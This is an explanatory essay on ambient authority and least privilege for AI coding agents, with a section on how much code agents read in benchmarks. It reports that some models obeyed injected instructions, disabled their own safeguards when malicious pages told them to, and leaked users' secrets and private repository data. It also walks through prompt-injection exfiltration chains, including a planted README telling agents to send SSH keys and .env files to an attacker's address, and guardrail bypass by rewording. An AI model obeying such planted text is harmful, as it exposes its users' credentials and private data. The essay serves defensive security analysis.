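# Ambient filesystem authority and least privilege for context-hungry AI agents

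## Ambient authority, least privilege and what an agent can read

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to read files or run commands. Many agents, especially those that write software, run on a person's own computer under that person's account and can usually open every file the person can. These files include saved passwords, tax returns and work for other clients, as well as the current project. Computer security specialists call this ambient authority, meaning that a program gets its access from the account it runs under and can use that access just by naming a file. Under an older principle, least privilege, a program should have only the access its current job requires.

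Agents make least privilege hard to apply. An agent often has to look through many files before anyone, including its user, can tell which ones the job requires. The text of a file can also change what the agent does next, so a stranger who gets a sentence into the right document may be able to steer a program that has free access to someone else's disk.

### The model, the harness and the context

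A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, opens files and runs commands, and can also refuse to. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running `cat README.md` to print that file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

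A model's context is the text it is given at each step. It grows with every round, and once the agent has read a file, the file's contents are in the context along with the user's words.

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user doesn't name any files, and the guide says users don't need to. Finding the right files is a large part of what people want the agent to do.

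### Why a local agent runs as its user

When someone starts a program from a terminal, the operating system normally runs it under that person's account and checks each file request against the account's permissions. It treats an agent like any other program. The same guide from Anthropic lists the files in the project folder, "plus files elsewhere with your permission", among what Claude Code can reach. The list also includes the terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

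Anthropic's security documentation explains how those two statements, which seem slightly at odds, fit together. In the mode where the user approves actions by hand, the harness asks for approval before its file tools read or write outside the starting folder. This boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved prompt or a shell command can reach protected university data or authentication keys.

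Most operating systems attach to each file a list of who may do what with it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that running programs appear and vanish too quickly for anyone to keep such lists current, so designers listed user accounts, which change rarely and which administrators can enumerate. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. A developer's computer therefore has an entry for the developer but none for the agent that is fixing a payment test this afternoon. This is tolerable for a calculator or a text editor, whose author decided in advance what it does, but an agent's behaviour depends on what somebody typed a minute ago and on what it has read since.

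### Opening a file by name, and receiving one already open

When a program calls `open("notes.txt")`, the string "notes.txt" only identifies a file. Any program could produce the same string, so it is no evidence that the caller should have access. The operating system checks the file's permissions against the account running the process and opens the file if they allow it. The call doesn't specify on whose behalf the program is acting. The same call with the path of a private key would also succeed if the account can read it.

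The alternative is for another program, a launcher, to open `notes.txt` first and pass along the result. On Unix-like systems the result is a file descriptor, a small number such as 3 that refers to an entry in a table the operating system keeps for the process. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that a descriptor differs from a name because it encodes what its holder may do (read, write or both) and because a process cannot obtain a new one by guessing numbers. The process has to inherit the descriptor from the process that started it or receive it from another process that deliberately passes it on.

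A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that the bearer may access the object named on it. Miller and colleagues stress that with access lists, naming a resource and having the right to use it are always separate.

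Passing a program an open file does not by itself confine the program, which on an ordinary system can still call `open` with any filename. Confinement also requires removing that ability, and the later discussion of object-capability designs for agents covers systems that do so.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or a program error can do. They also noted that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it.

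A companion rule in the same paper is that the default should be no access, with the system listing the conditions under which it permits some. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which a user soon complains about, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be blocked, and nobody notices. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents routinely reverse this default by inheriting the user's access to files, credentials and the network once installed.

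The "job" in the principle is hard to define for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and outsiders can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has only a request in ordinary language. "Comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" requires write access to one comment box on one page of a code-hosting site, and a follow-up request for a summary of the issue requires different access. Unlike the request to comment, "Fix the failing tests" doesn't even name the resource involved.

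### Hardy's compiler

Excess authority can do harm even when the program holding it has no malicious code or obvious bug. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler record them in (SYSX)STAT and gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing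 records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write only to (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence.

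Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the company, and "has no way to keep them apart". Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some needed authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen boolean operators. He preferred capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

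A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. An agent fits this description quite well. Hegelich and colleagues identify its two masters as the person who installed it and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent may use its permissions regardless of where the triggering instruction came from. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for checking whether the right person authorised the specific action, since the agent's possession of a valid credential does little to establish this.

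The comparison is imperfect, though. Hardy's culprit had an account on the machine, with fewer rights than the compiler, but someone who plants text in a public document needs no account. A local agent also has only its user's authority, which it uses for honest and dishonest purposes alike, so a system call for choosing between authorities wouldn't help. The harm is usually different too. An unwanted write destroyed Tymshare's records, which somebody was bound to discover, whereas copying a key leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed.

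### When instructions and data are the same text

The largest difference is in how an outsider can influence the program. Hardy's user could supply a file name, and the compiler treated it as a file name. The compiler's programmers knew on whose behalf it made each write, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. No line of code in an agent records that knowledge. The model receives the user's request, the harness's standing instructions and the contents of a downloaded file as one body of text, and the next tool call depends on all of it. Harnesses do label the parts. Codex, as Bolin describes it, gives each item in its initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight the content should have, but this is a much weaker control than a file permission.

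Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him. SQL injection, the older attack, smuggles commands into a database through a web form. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, which only predict the next piece of text from the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do when an attack succeeds.

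Training models to ignore every instruction they find in a file would make them much less useful. A README file, the introductory document that comes with most software packages, often explains how to run the tests, and a coding agent should normally follow those instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and that summarizing one issue well may require following its pointer to another. They distinguish such instructions from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

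Models have become much better at distinguishing instructions from data. Willison (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in a mode where a second model reviews actions. He wanted more independent confirmation, though, and doubted that the defence would catch a malicious package whose installation looks like a routine step in running a project's tests. The result does not really contradict David C.'s view that nobody can guarantee the separation of instructions from data, because a low failure rate is not a guarantee, particularly when attackers can keep rewording their attempts.

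### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A planted instruction in the context does little harm if the agent has nothing worth stealing or nowhere to send it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Security practitioners call this theft exfiltration.

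The outward channel is easy to underestimate. Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen text in its address, even a request to load an image, and so can a link for the user to click. He also blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources until all three conditions hold without anyone intending it.

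Removing any one of the three stops this particular attack, so limiting file access is useful even if models never become immune to injection. Narrower access also helps when there is no attacker. For example, an agent can't mistakenly paste a configuration file into a public bug report if it can't read the file.

### A failing payment test

One example helps compare the ways of narrowing access. A developer keeps an online shop's code in `~/work/shop`, where `~` is her home folder. A payment test has started failing, so she starts an agent in that folder, under her own account and with network access, and asks it to fix the test. Her disk holds, among other things, the following.

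| Location | Contents | Needed for the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| `~/work/shop` | The shop's source code and the failing test | Yes, to read and change |
| `~/work/common` | Code that several projects share, including the faulty function | Yes, to read and change |
| A dependency's README, inside `~/work/shop` | Ordinary documentation and one planted instruction | Possibly, to read |
| `~/work/shop/.env.prod` | Passwords for the live shop | No |
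| `~/.ssh` | SSH keys, which log her in to servers | No |
| `~/tax` | Her tax records | No |
| `~/work/other-client` | Another client's code | No |

The agent runs the test and gets an error because a total is one cent off. The trace leads out of the project to a rounding function in `~/work/common`. The agent also opens the payment library's README to check what format the library expects. The README contains an instruction for automated assistants to collect the project's environment file and the user's SSH keys and post them to a "diagnostics" address. The harness appends the whole README to the context, including that instruction. If the model's next output is a command that reads `.env.prod` and sends it off, the command runs, because the operating system checks whether the developer may read the file, and she may.

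A grant is a decision to give an agent a stated kind of access to a stated resource. The ideal grants here would let the agent read and change the source code in `shop` and `common`, read the library's documentation and run the test. Access to the whole home folder is an over-grant, because it includes things the task does not need. Access to `~/work/shop` alone is both an under-grant and an over-grant. The agent could see the error but could not open the function that causes it, and it would also have access to `.env.prod`, which is in that folder and which the task does not need. Even with the ideal grants, the planted paragraph would still be in the context and the shop's source code could still be stolen. The developer also could not have written the ideal grants when she typed her request, because she learned that `common` mattered only after the agent had run the test.

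## How broad read access becomes a data leak

If the agent in the payment example obeys the instruction in the README, the shop's live passwords leave the developer's computer in four steps. The README's text enters the context, the agent reads `.env.prod`, the passwords enter the context, and a tool call sends them to the attacker's address. Each step also occurs in legitimate work, so a harness can't simply forbid it.

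### Untrusted text enters the context

An attacker first needs only a place to write where an agent will later read, such as a package's README or an issue, a post in which people report a bug or request a change in a software project. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* gives the example of a user who asks a model about an issue that contains malicious instructions. The model may then take sensitive actions through tool calls without the user knowing. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Marc David (2026) describes how the company Forever Security found a file for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions to install a malicious package. The company stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not determine how the file got there.

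Human review is a weak safeguard here. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that attackers could format an issue to hide text, so that a person viewing it saw nothing wrong but the assistant still received the text.

A harness could refuse to load anything a stranger might have written, but the payment agent has a good reason to open the library's README. *GitInject* (2026) recommends that agents triggered by issue comments respond only to comments from project members. That keeps outsiders from starting the agent, though a member may still point it at an outsider's issue in good faith. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, suggests having a separate context with no tools or credentials read the untrusted text and return only structured data. In the payment example, it might return that the library expects amounts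 in whole cents, and no field would contain the planted instruction. But somebody has to choose the fields beforehand, and a README is useful partly because it contains instructions nobody thought to ask for.

### The agent reads a private file

The planted text cannot expose the developer's secrets until the agent opens them, and ambient authority matters most at this step. In *Takedown* (2025), a malicious issue directed a coding agent to files on the user's machine outside its working folder, and the agent's file-reading tool opened them.

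Limiting which files the agent can reach can stop this, but only if the software enforces the limit correctly. Anthropic's official MCP server for Git had an option meant to restrict it to one repository. According to *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly check requested paths against that limit, so a request could reach locations outside the repository.

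The other remedy is to keep sensitive data off the laptop. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, advises companies to keep production passwords in a secrets manager, a service that stores them centrally, and to give laptops only development credentials. This would remove `.env.prod` from the shop folder, but it wouldn't protect the developer's tax records, which still have to be stored somewhere.

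### The contents enter the context

Once the file-reading tool returns a file containing passwords, the model can copy them into anything it writes, including a commit message or a bug report. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the passwords have already left the machine, although they went to a company the developer chose.

A harness could scan each tool result and blank out strings that look like keys. This works best for credentials with a recognisable format, and would probably miss most of the sensitive information in the tax records or the other client's code. An attack can also bypass this filter, because one shell command can read a file and transmit it without printing anything. The tool result then shows only that the command finished, so the filter has no file contents to scan.

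When a file's contents pass through the context, the harness can restrict the agent's later actions more tightly. Adversa AI advises buyers to ask whether an agent can refuse tool calls whose arguments came from fetched content. To support this, the harness must track where text came from, which is what information-flow control does.

### A tool call carries the data out

The last step of a leak may not look like sending data. *Takedown* describes an attack in which the agent drew a diagram, and the software that displayed it sent the stolen key to the attacker's server in a request for an image.

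GitHub has twice blocked this kind of data leak in Copilot Chat, its coding assistant. Willison (2024) describes the first fix, which blocked images from untrusted domains. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found a way around such restrictions through GitHub's own infrastructure, and could silently take source code and secrets from private repositories. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub responded by turning off all image display in the chat. That fix works regardless of how persuasive the attacker's text is, but users lost a feature, and destinations that a product has to trust remain a problem for any such rule.

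An agent with a shell has many more ways to send data out, since it can use any command that contacts the network. Adversa AI recommends asking the user to confirm each new destination, and showing the actual data in the request rather than a template with blanks. If no one is there to confirm, the harness should refuse. Repairing the rounding function doesn't require connecting to an unfamiliar "diagnostics" address, so this rule would protect the shop's passwords even after the first three steps had succeeded. The company also recommends logging every tool call with its actual arguments. The log can't prevent the leak, but without it the developer would struggle to work out which passwords to change.

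### Copilot CLI and the 28 seconds

Adversa AI tested the whole chain on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, and published the result in early October 2026. According to Heaton, the researchers used autopilot mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval, and had it read a single web page. The page contained instructions in a form that safety filters could not parse. The agent recovered the instructions and treated them as its own plan. The contents of a `.env.prod` file reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that the data had been sent.

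Such a file usually sits in the project folder, so confining the agent to that folder would probably not have helped, but blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would have.

The outcome depended on which model handled the session. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. Heaton doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 50% is hard to generalise from, but the models clearly differed. Copilot also has a setting that picks the model automatically. The user then "does not choose, and does not see" which one is running, according to Adversa AI.

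GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. It told the news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. GitHub explains its reasoning in the public rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. It does not reward reports that only show untrusted content influencing Copilot's output. A report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete impact, such as data exposed across repositories or an action that skipped a confirmation the product requires. Autopilot doesn't require confirmation, and the agent read a file its user was entitled to read, so by this standard the permission system worked as designed.

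A flaw that did enter CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, shows how a listed vulnerability differs from the `.env.prod` case. Rapid7, a security company, describes how a malicious repository nested inside a project could make Copilot CLI versions before 1.0.43 run an attacker's commands without the user's awareness or approval. Git executed those commands from a configuration the user had never approved, whereas in the `.env.prod` case the model chose the steps, in a mode the user had switched on.

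Heaton replies that if GitHub considers customers responsible for what the agent reads and what it can reach while reading, customers should restrict both. Adversa AI's remark about automatic model selection is a more direct objection, because users can hardly accept a risk that changes with a model they can't see. A developer who uses an agent to look up an error message has also agreed only to let it read a web page, not to let the page's author read the developer's passwords.

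GitHub has a point. No supplier can promise that a model will resist every injection, and a company that treated each successful injection as a separate bug would never finish fixing them. But that argument concerns the model's behaviour. The critics seem to have the better case on whether an unattended mode should be able to open password files and contact unknown servers unless the user forbids it.

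### One token for many repositories

The same chain works without a local disk. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent use a person's GitHub account through a token, a string that works much like a password. This gives the agent ambient authority over the account, since the server, according to the bounty rules, "can reach whatever you can reach".

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack that exploited broad read access. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), an attacker placed hidden instructions in a public repository, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude read them through the MCP server. The agent then collected access tokens from a separate, private repository and sent them out with a later tool call. Nothing stopped the agent because, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the user's token gave blanket access to all the repositories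 it covered, and the server did not ask for confirmation of individual reads.

The two accounts differ on where the instructions were, in a file according to the first and in an issue according to the second. An issue would make the attack easier, because on most public projects a stranger can open one without approval, whereas a maintainer normally has to accept a new file.

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Unlike the ideal grants in the payment example, this limit would have been easy to specify in advance, at least for a user who only wanted help with that repository's issues.

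Standing access of this kind is still common. Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, describes a weakness in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. An outsider could post an issue on an organisation's public repository and obtain material from its private ones, because the workflow had permission to read them all. *GitInject* reports a smaller leak from a workflow built on the coding agent Cline. Anyone could start the workflow with a comment, and an issue disguised as a routine request led the agent to post a list of the owner's private repositories where any reader of the issue could see it.

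### Malicious packages

A malicious software package can steal the same files without manipulating a model. One worm spread through npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, infecting more than 400 packages and stealing cloud keys and deployment secrets from developers' machines, according to Heaton's summary of a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

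Code from a package, like the agent, normally runs under the user's account. It can open `.env.prod` and transmit the contents itself, so the secrets never enter the model's context and the model never gets a suspicious request to refuse. If one of the shop's dependencies were infected, the payment agent could leak every file in the developer's home folder just by running the failing test. Restricting only the agent's own file tools would not prevent this, because the restriction has to cover every process the agent starts.

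The worm also used agents to stay on the machine. It planted hooks, settings that trigger a command, so that it would run again when a developer opened a project or started a session with a coding agent. If the settings file is in a shared repository, every colleague who downloads the latest code receives it. Heaton therefore recommends that teams review changes to agent settings as carefully as changes to code.

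Flaws in the agents themselves have also let outside code run. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight that let a repository from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no fix when the article appeared in September. That same month, Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) described a flaw in four agents that affected plugins a user had pinned to one version. The owner of the plugin's repository could substitute malicious code without the user clicking anything.

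Injection and malicious code can also work together, as in the Downloads folder case, where the planted text included an instruction for the agent to install the package. Inspecting a repository for harmful code may not catch this. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking repository put Claude Code's user at risk of losing credentials and control of the machine.

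### Leaks and deletions

Leaks and accidental file damage require different kinds of access, though people often discuss them together. A leak requires read permission and a way to send the data out, while deleting or overwriting files requires only write permission. An agent that gets a path wrong while clearing old test output can destroy `~/work/common` without an attacker or an internet connection.

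Deletion and leaks require different protections. If the developer made everything outside `shop` and `common` read-only, the agent could no longer delete her tax records, but it could steal them as easily as before. She can restore deleted code from a backup. After a leak, she can change a password but not the information in her tax return, and she may not know that anything was taken.

Write access can still contribute to a leak. An agent that can change a startup script or its own settings can arrange for a command to run in a later session, possibly with more access than it has now. Read-only access to those files prevents this.

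### How far better models help

If models never obeyed planted instructions, the chain would break between its first and second steps, and users could give agents broad access at much less risk. Measurements from 2026 show uneven resistance to these instructions.

Attack success rates vary widely between tests. The test of Anthropic's newer models mentioned earlier had no successes in 720 attempts. *GitInject* reports that one attempt to extract a credential failed five times out of five on each of three Gemini models, but the Cline workflow in the same study leaked its owner's list of private repositories. The Copilot CLI attack had a 50% success rate on one model, and two others refused. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* gives an 84% success rate for data theft with AIShellJack, a test framework that plants instructions in the rules files coding editors treat as trusted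 configuration. Those tests used older models, and rules files are a hard case because the agent is supposed to obey them.

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 720, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.4%, so seeing no successes in the larger test is good evidence that the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below 0.4%. For n = 5, p would have to exceed about 45%, so five failures are compatible with an attack that works quite often.

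Even a 0.4% success rate can matter when an attacker can repeat an attack with little effort. If 10,000 agents read a planted README in a popular library, about 40 would leak data at that rate. The 0.4% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far smaller, but the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers try to find ones that differ. The assistant examined in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so attackers could practise on their own repositories before targeting valuable ones. Cross reports that the agent in the Agentic Workflows case refused at first, but that a slight change of wording got past GitHub's guardrails.

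Resistance can also change without the user noticing. Adversa AI had used the technique from its Grok test to get around the content rules of Google's Gemini, but its success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026. Adversa could not tell whether new filters, a new model version or both were responsible. It is difficult to base a security policy on an improvement that nobody outside the supplier can explain, since a later update might undo it.

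A model that resists injected text also can't make up for weaknesses in the software around it. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reports flaws in the browsers inside five coding tools that could let malicious pages steal credentials and read local files. The pages could also cause agents to disable their own safeguards, which is a reason to put important limits where the model can't change them. Adversa AI argues that defenders don't need to fix the problem in the model at all, because the controls that contain it belong in the harness. The company sells a product of that type, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the npm worm supports it, because a model's resistance to injected text wouldn't stop code that reads the files itself.

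Better models prevent leaks by refusing more planted instructions, but they don't reduce what an attacker gets when an attack succeeds. An agent that obeys one planted instruction in a thousand can still leak both the SSH keys and the shop's passwords that one time, if the developer's account can read them.

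## How much agents need to read

Narrower read access would reduce what an attacker can steal, but it could stop the agent from doing its job. The usual argument for broad access is that nobody knows beforehand which files a task will need, so any limit will sometimes hide a necessary file, as a limit at `~/work/shop` would in the payment example. The strength of this argument depends on how much material a typical task requires and how much an agent has to look through to find it.

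### The code a repair needs

The most detailed measurements come from *CONTEXTBENCH*, a benchmark published in February 2026. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 software repositories in eight programming languages. In each task, an agent receives a report of a problem in a real project and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. For every task, experienced developers marked the code someone would need to see to write that change. This code is called the gold context.

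The annotators started from the fix the project had adopted and traced the functions, classes and data that the changed lines depended on. To check that the marked code was enough, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only that code and let it try five times. If at least one attempt passed the tests, a second annotator removed anything that looked redundant. If all five failed, two more annotators each made a new annotation, and the three then agreed on a final version. Some gold contexts may therefore rest on agreement alone. Each annotation took about 40 minutes on average.

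Altogether they marked 522,115 lines in 4,548 files across 1,136 tasks, an average of about 460 lines and 4 files per task. The average line count varies by language, from about 225 for Python to about 916 for C.

These figures are probably high for everyday work. The benchmark favours tasks that few agents had solved and whose fixes touched many scattered files, and it excludes tasks that needed little code. The gold contexts are also claimed to be compact, but not to be the smallest possible.

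### Recall and precision

The evaluation software logged the code each agent looked at. Before submitting a fix, the agent also had to list the files and lines it considered essential, and the main scores compare this list with the gold context. Recall is the share of the gold context that the list includes, and precision is the share of the list that belongs to the gold context. If the gold context has 100 lines and the agent lists 200 lines, including 60 of those 100, its recall is 60% (60/100) and its precision is 30% (60/200).

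The table gives average scores on a subset of 500 tasks. Five agents ran with GPT-5. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, works through ordinary shell commands and also ran with three other models.

| Agent and model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 61% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
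| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 73% | 54% | 48% | 23% | 49% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 73% | 40% | 47% | 20% | 49% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 72% | 34% | 58% | 20% | 51% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 67% | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 75% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 66% | 69% | 40% | 49% | 40% |

With GPT-5, more than two thirds of the lines that agents called essential were outside the gold context, and the agents still missed between 39% and 54% of the lines they needed. More elaborate search tools made little difference. Of the five agents, Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, solved the most tasks, but the plain shell agent had the best line recall.

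*CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that all the models favour recall over precision. Its line-level results support this for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 favoured precision. Those two listed less irrelevant code, but they missed more of the code they needed and solved the fewest tasks.

Some of the extra reading may have been useful despite the low precision, because code can help an agent understand a project without being essential to the fix. The models also read fairly little in total. Multiplying the average number of retrieval steps by the average lines per step gives roughly 700 lines per task for GPT-5 and 265 for Devstral 2, including repeated readings of the same passage.

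### Finding code and then leaving it out

Agents also left needed code out of their final lists after finding it. GPT-5 omitted 18% of the gold context it had seen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each omitted over 40%. These figures are an imperfect measure of use, since a model might use a passage without listing it. But where an agent opened the right file and didn't use it, wider access wouldn't have helped.

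The four models rank in the same order on file recall and on tasks solved, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last. Four models are too few to establish much, and a stronger model may simply be better at both finding code and writing it.

Individual failures show the connection more directly. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the bug report described a collision between database table names. Agentless retrieved ten files, half of them from the folder that defines database models, but not the file containing the check that produced the error, and its later steps edited the wrong code. In another Django task, OpenHands searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code and fixed the bug there. It left the same bug in the code for two other databases, although it had listed both of their folders and reproduced the bug in one of them. Both agents could read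 the whole repository, so limited access didn't cause these failures.

### Why the smallest sufficient set appears only afterwards

The annotators worked from the finished fix, whereas an agent starts from a symptom, which may point to the wrong part of the project. Once someone knows a working fix, the code needed is fairly definite. For 82 tasks, the annotators derived separate gold contexts from two different working fixes, and on average 95% of the combined code appeared in both. But anyone who sets permissions before the work begins has to do so without knowing the fix.

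A harness could use a search index to predict which files an agent will need. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested methods that rank a repository's files by likely relevance to a task. A combination of two methods put at least one needed file in its top twenty in 82% of 287 tasks. If the harness let the agent open only those twenty files, the agent would have none of the files it needed in the other 18%.

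Sometimes the answer is outside the repository. Qin and Xie collected 50 reports in which the cause was another project's code, an external service or the user's own mistake. Simple cut-offs on the ranking scores could identify these reports only by rejecting so many ordinary cases that overall results got worse. An agent therefore needs either some extra access for searching or a way to get more access as it learns what the task involves.

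### Listing names, searching text and reading files

An agent can be allowed to search widely without being allowed to read every file. Listing a folder reveals file names, a text search returns matching lines, and reading a file puts its contents in the context. In the payment example, listing `~/work` would show that `common` exists, and searching for the function named in the error trace would show where it is. The agent would then need to read only one file in `common`.

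Listing files exposes less than searching or reading them, though a file name such as `divorce-settlement.pdf` can be revealing. Searching can expose almost as much as reading, since a search for "password" would return the matching lines of `.env.prod`. A search program must also open every file it checks, so an operating system can't let the agent run one without also letting the agent read those files. The harness could run the search itself and return only the names of matching files, but a manipulated agent could still work out a password by searching for one guess after another.

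In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that these preliminary steps, listing and searching, took about 43% of agents' turns across several benchmarks. On questions about a large collection of office documents, the share was between 57% and 89%, depending on the model and how the researchers arranged the files. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per question when the files had descriptive names and were all in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names in folders nested ten deep. Clear names therefore seem to let an agent find more through listing alone, before it opens anything private.

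Agents can search far more files than they change. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, assembled 138 tasks from repositories that contained 3,337 files on average. The average fix changed 2.5 files. One command that searches an entire repository of that size opens thousands of files and may return a dozen lines.

### Whether a written guide can replace exploration

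An agent might need less access for searching if a guide showed it where to look. Many projects now include a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the repository and how to work on it. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents with and without such files on 138 tasks of their own and 300 from an established benchmark.

Context files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established benchmark and by 2 points on the new one. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. The model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Agents given either kind of file searched more, read more files and ran more tests.

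Most of the context files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took about as many steps as agents without one to reach a file that the real fix had changed. One model took more steps with an overview, partly because it searched for a context file that the harness had already put in its context.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with two newer agents on 17 tasks. Neither the full file nor a set of optional topic pages had a measurable effect on correctness. Agents that nearly succeeded usually failed through poor implementation. One agent, for example, retried requests after a login token had failed, although the task called for refreshing the token beforehand. The study is too small to rule out modest benefits, and on one project a warning about slow tests did seem to save an agent time. But neither study suggests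 that a written overview would let a harness safely remove the agent's ability to explore.

### Newer models

The models tested in *CONTEXTBENCH* date from 2025. More recent ones still read a good deal that they don't appear to use. Park and colleagues ran tests on models that included some from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families. They counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By this measure, agents used 29% of the text they read from files. The true figure is probably higher, because an agent can learn from a file that the bug is elsewhere and never mention the file again.

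In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie logged agents running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a smaller model, and found that they opened none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues report that agents failed to reach any file changed by the real fix in only 3% of cases. The two studies count different kinds of files. An agent writing a repair will usually come across the file it has to change, but many of the targets in *Agent Retrieval Bench* are related tests or supporting files that the agent only needs to consult. The 3% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary bug fixing.

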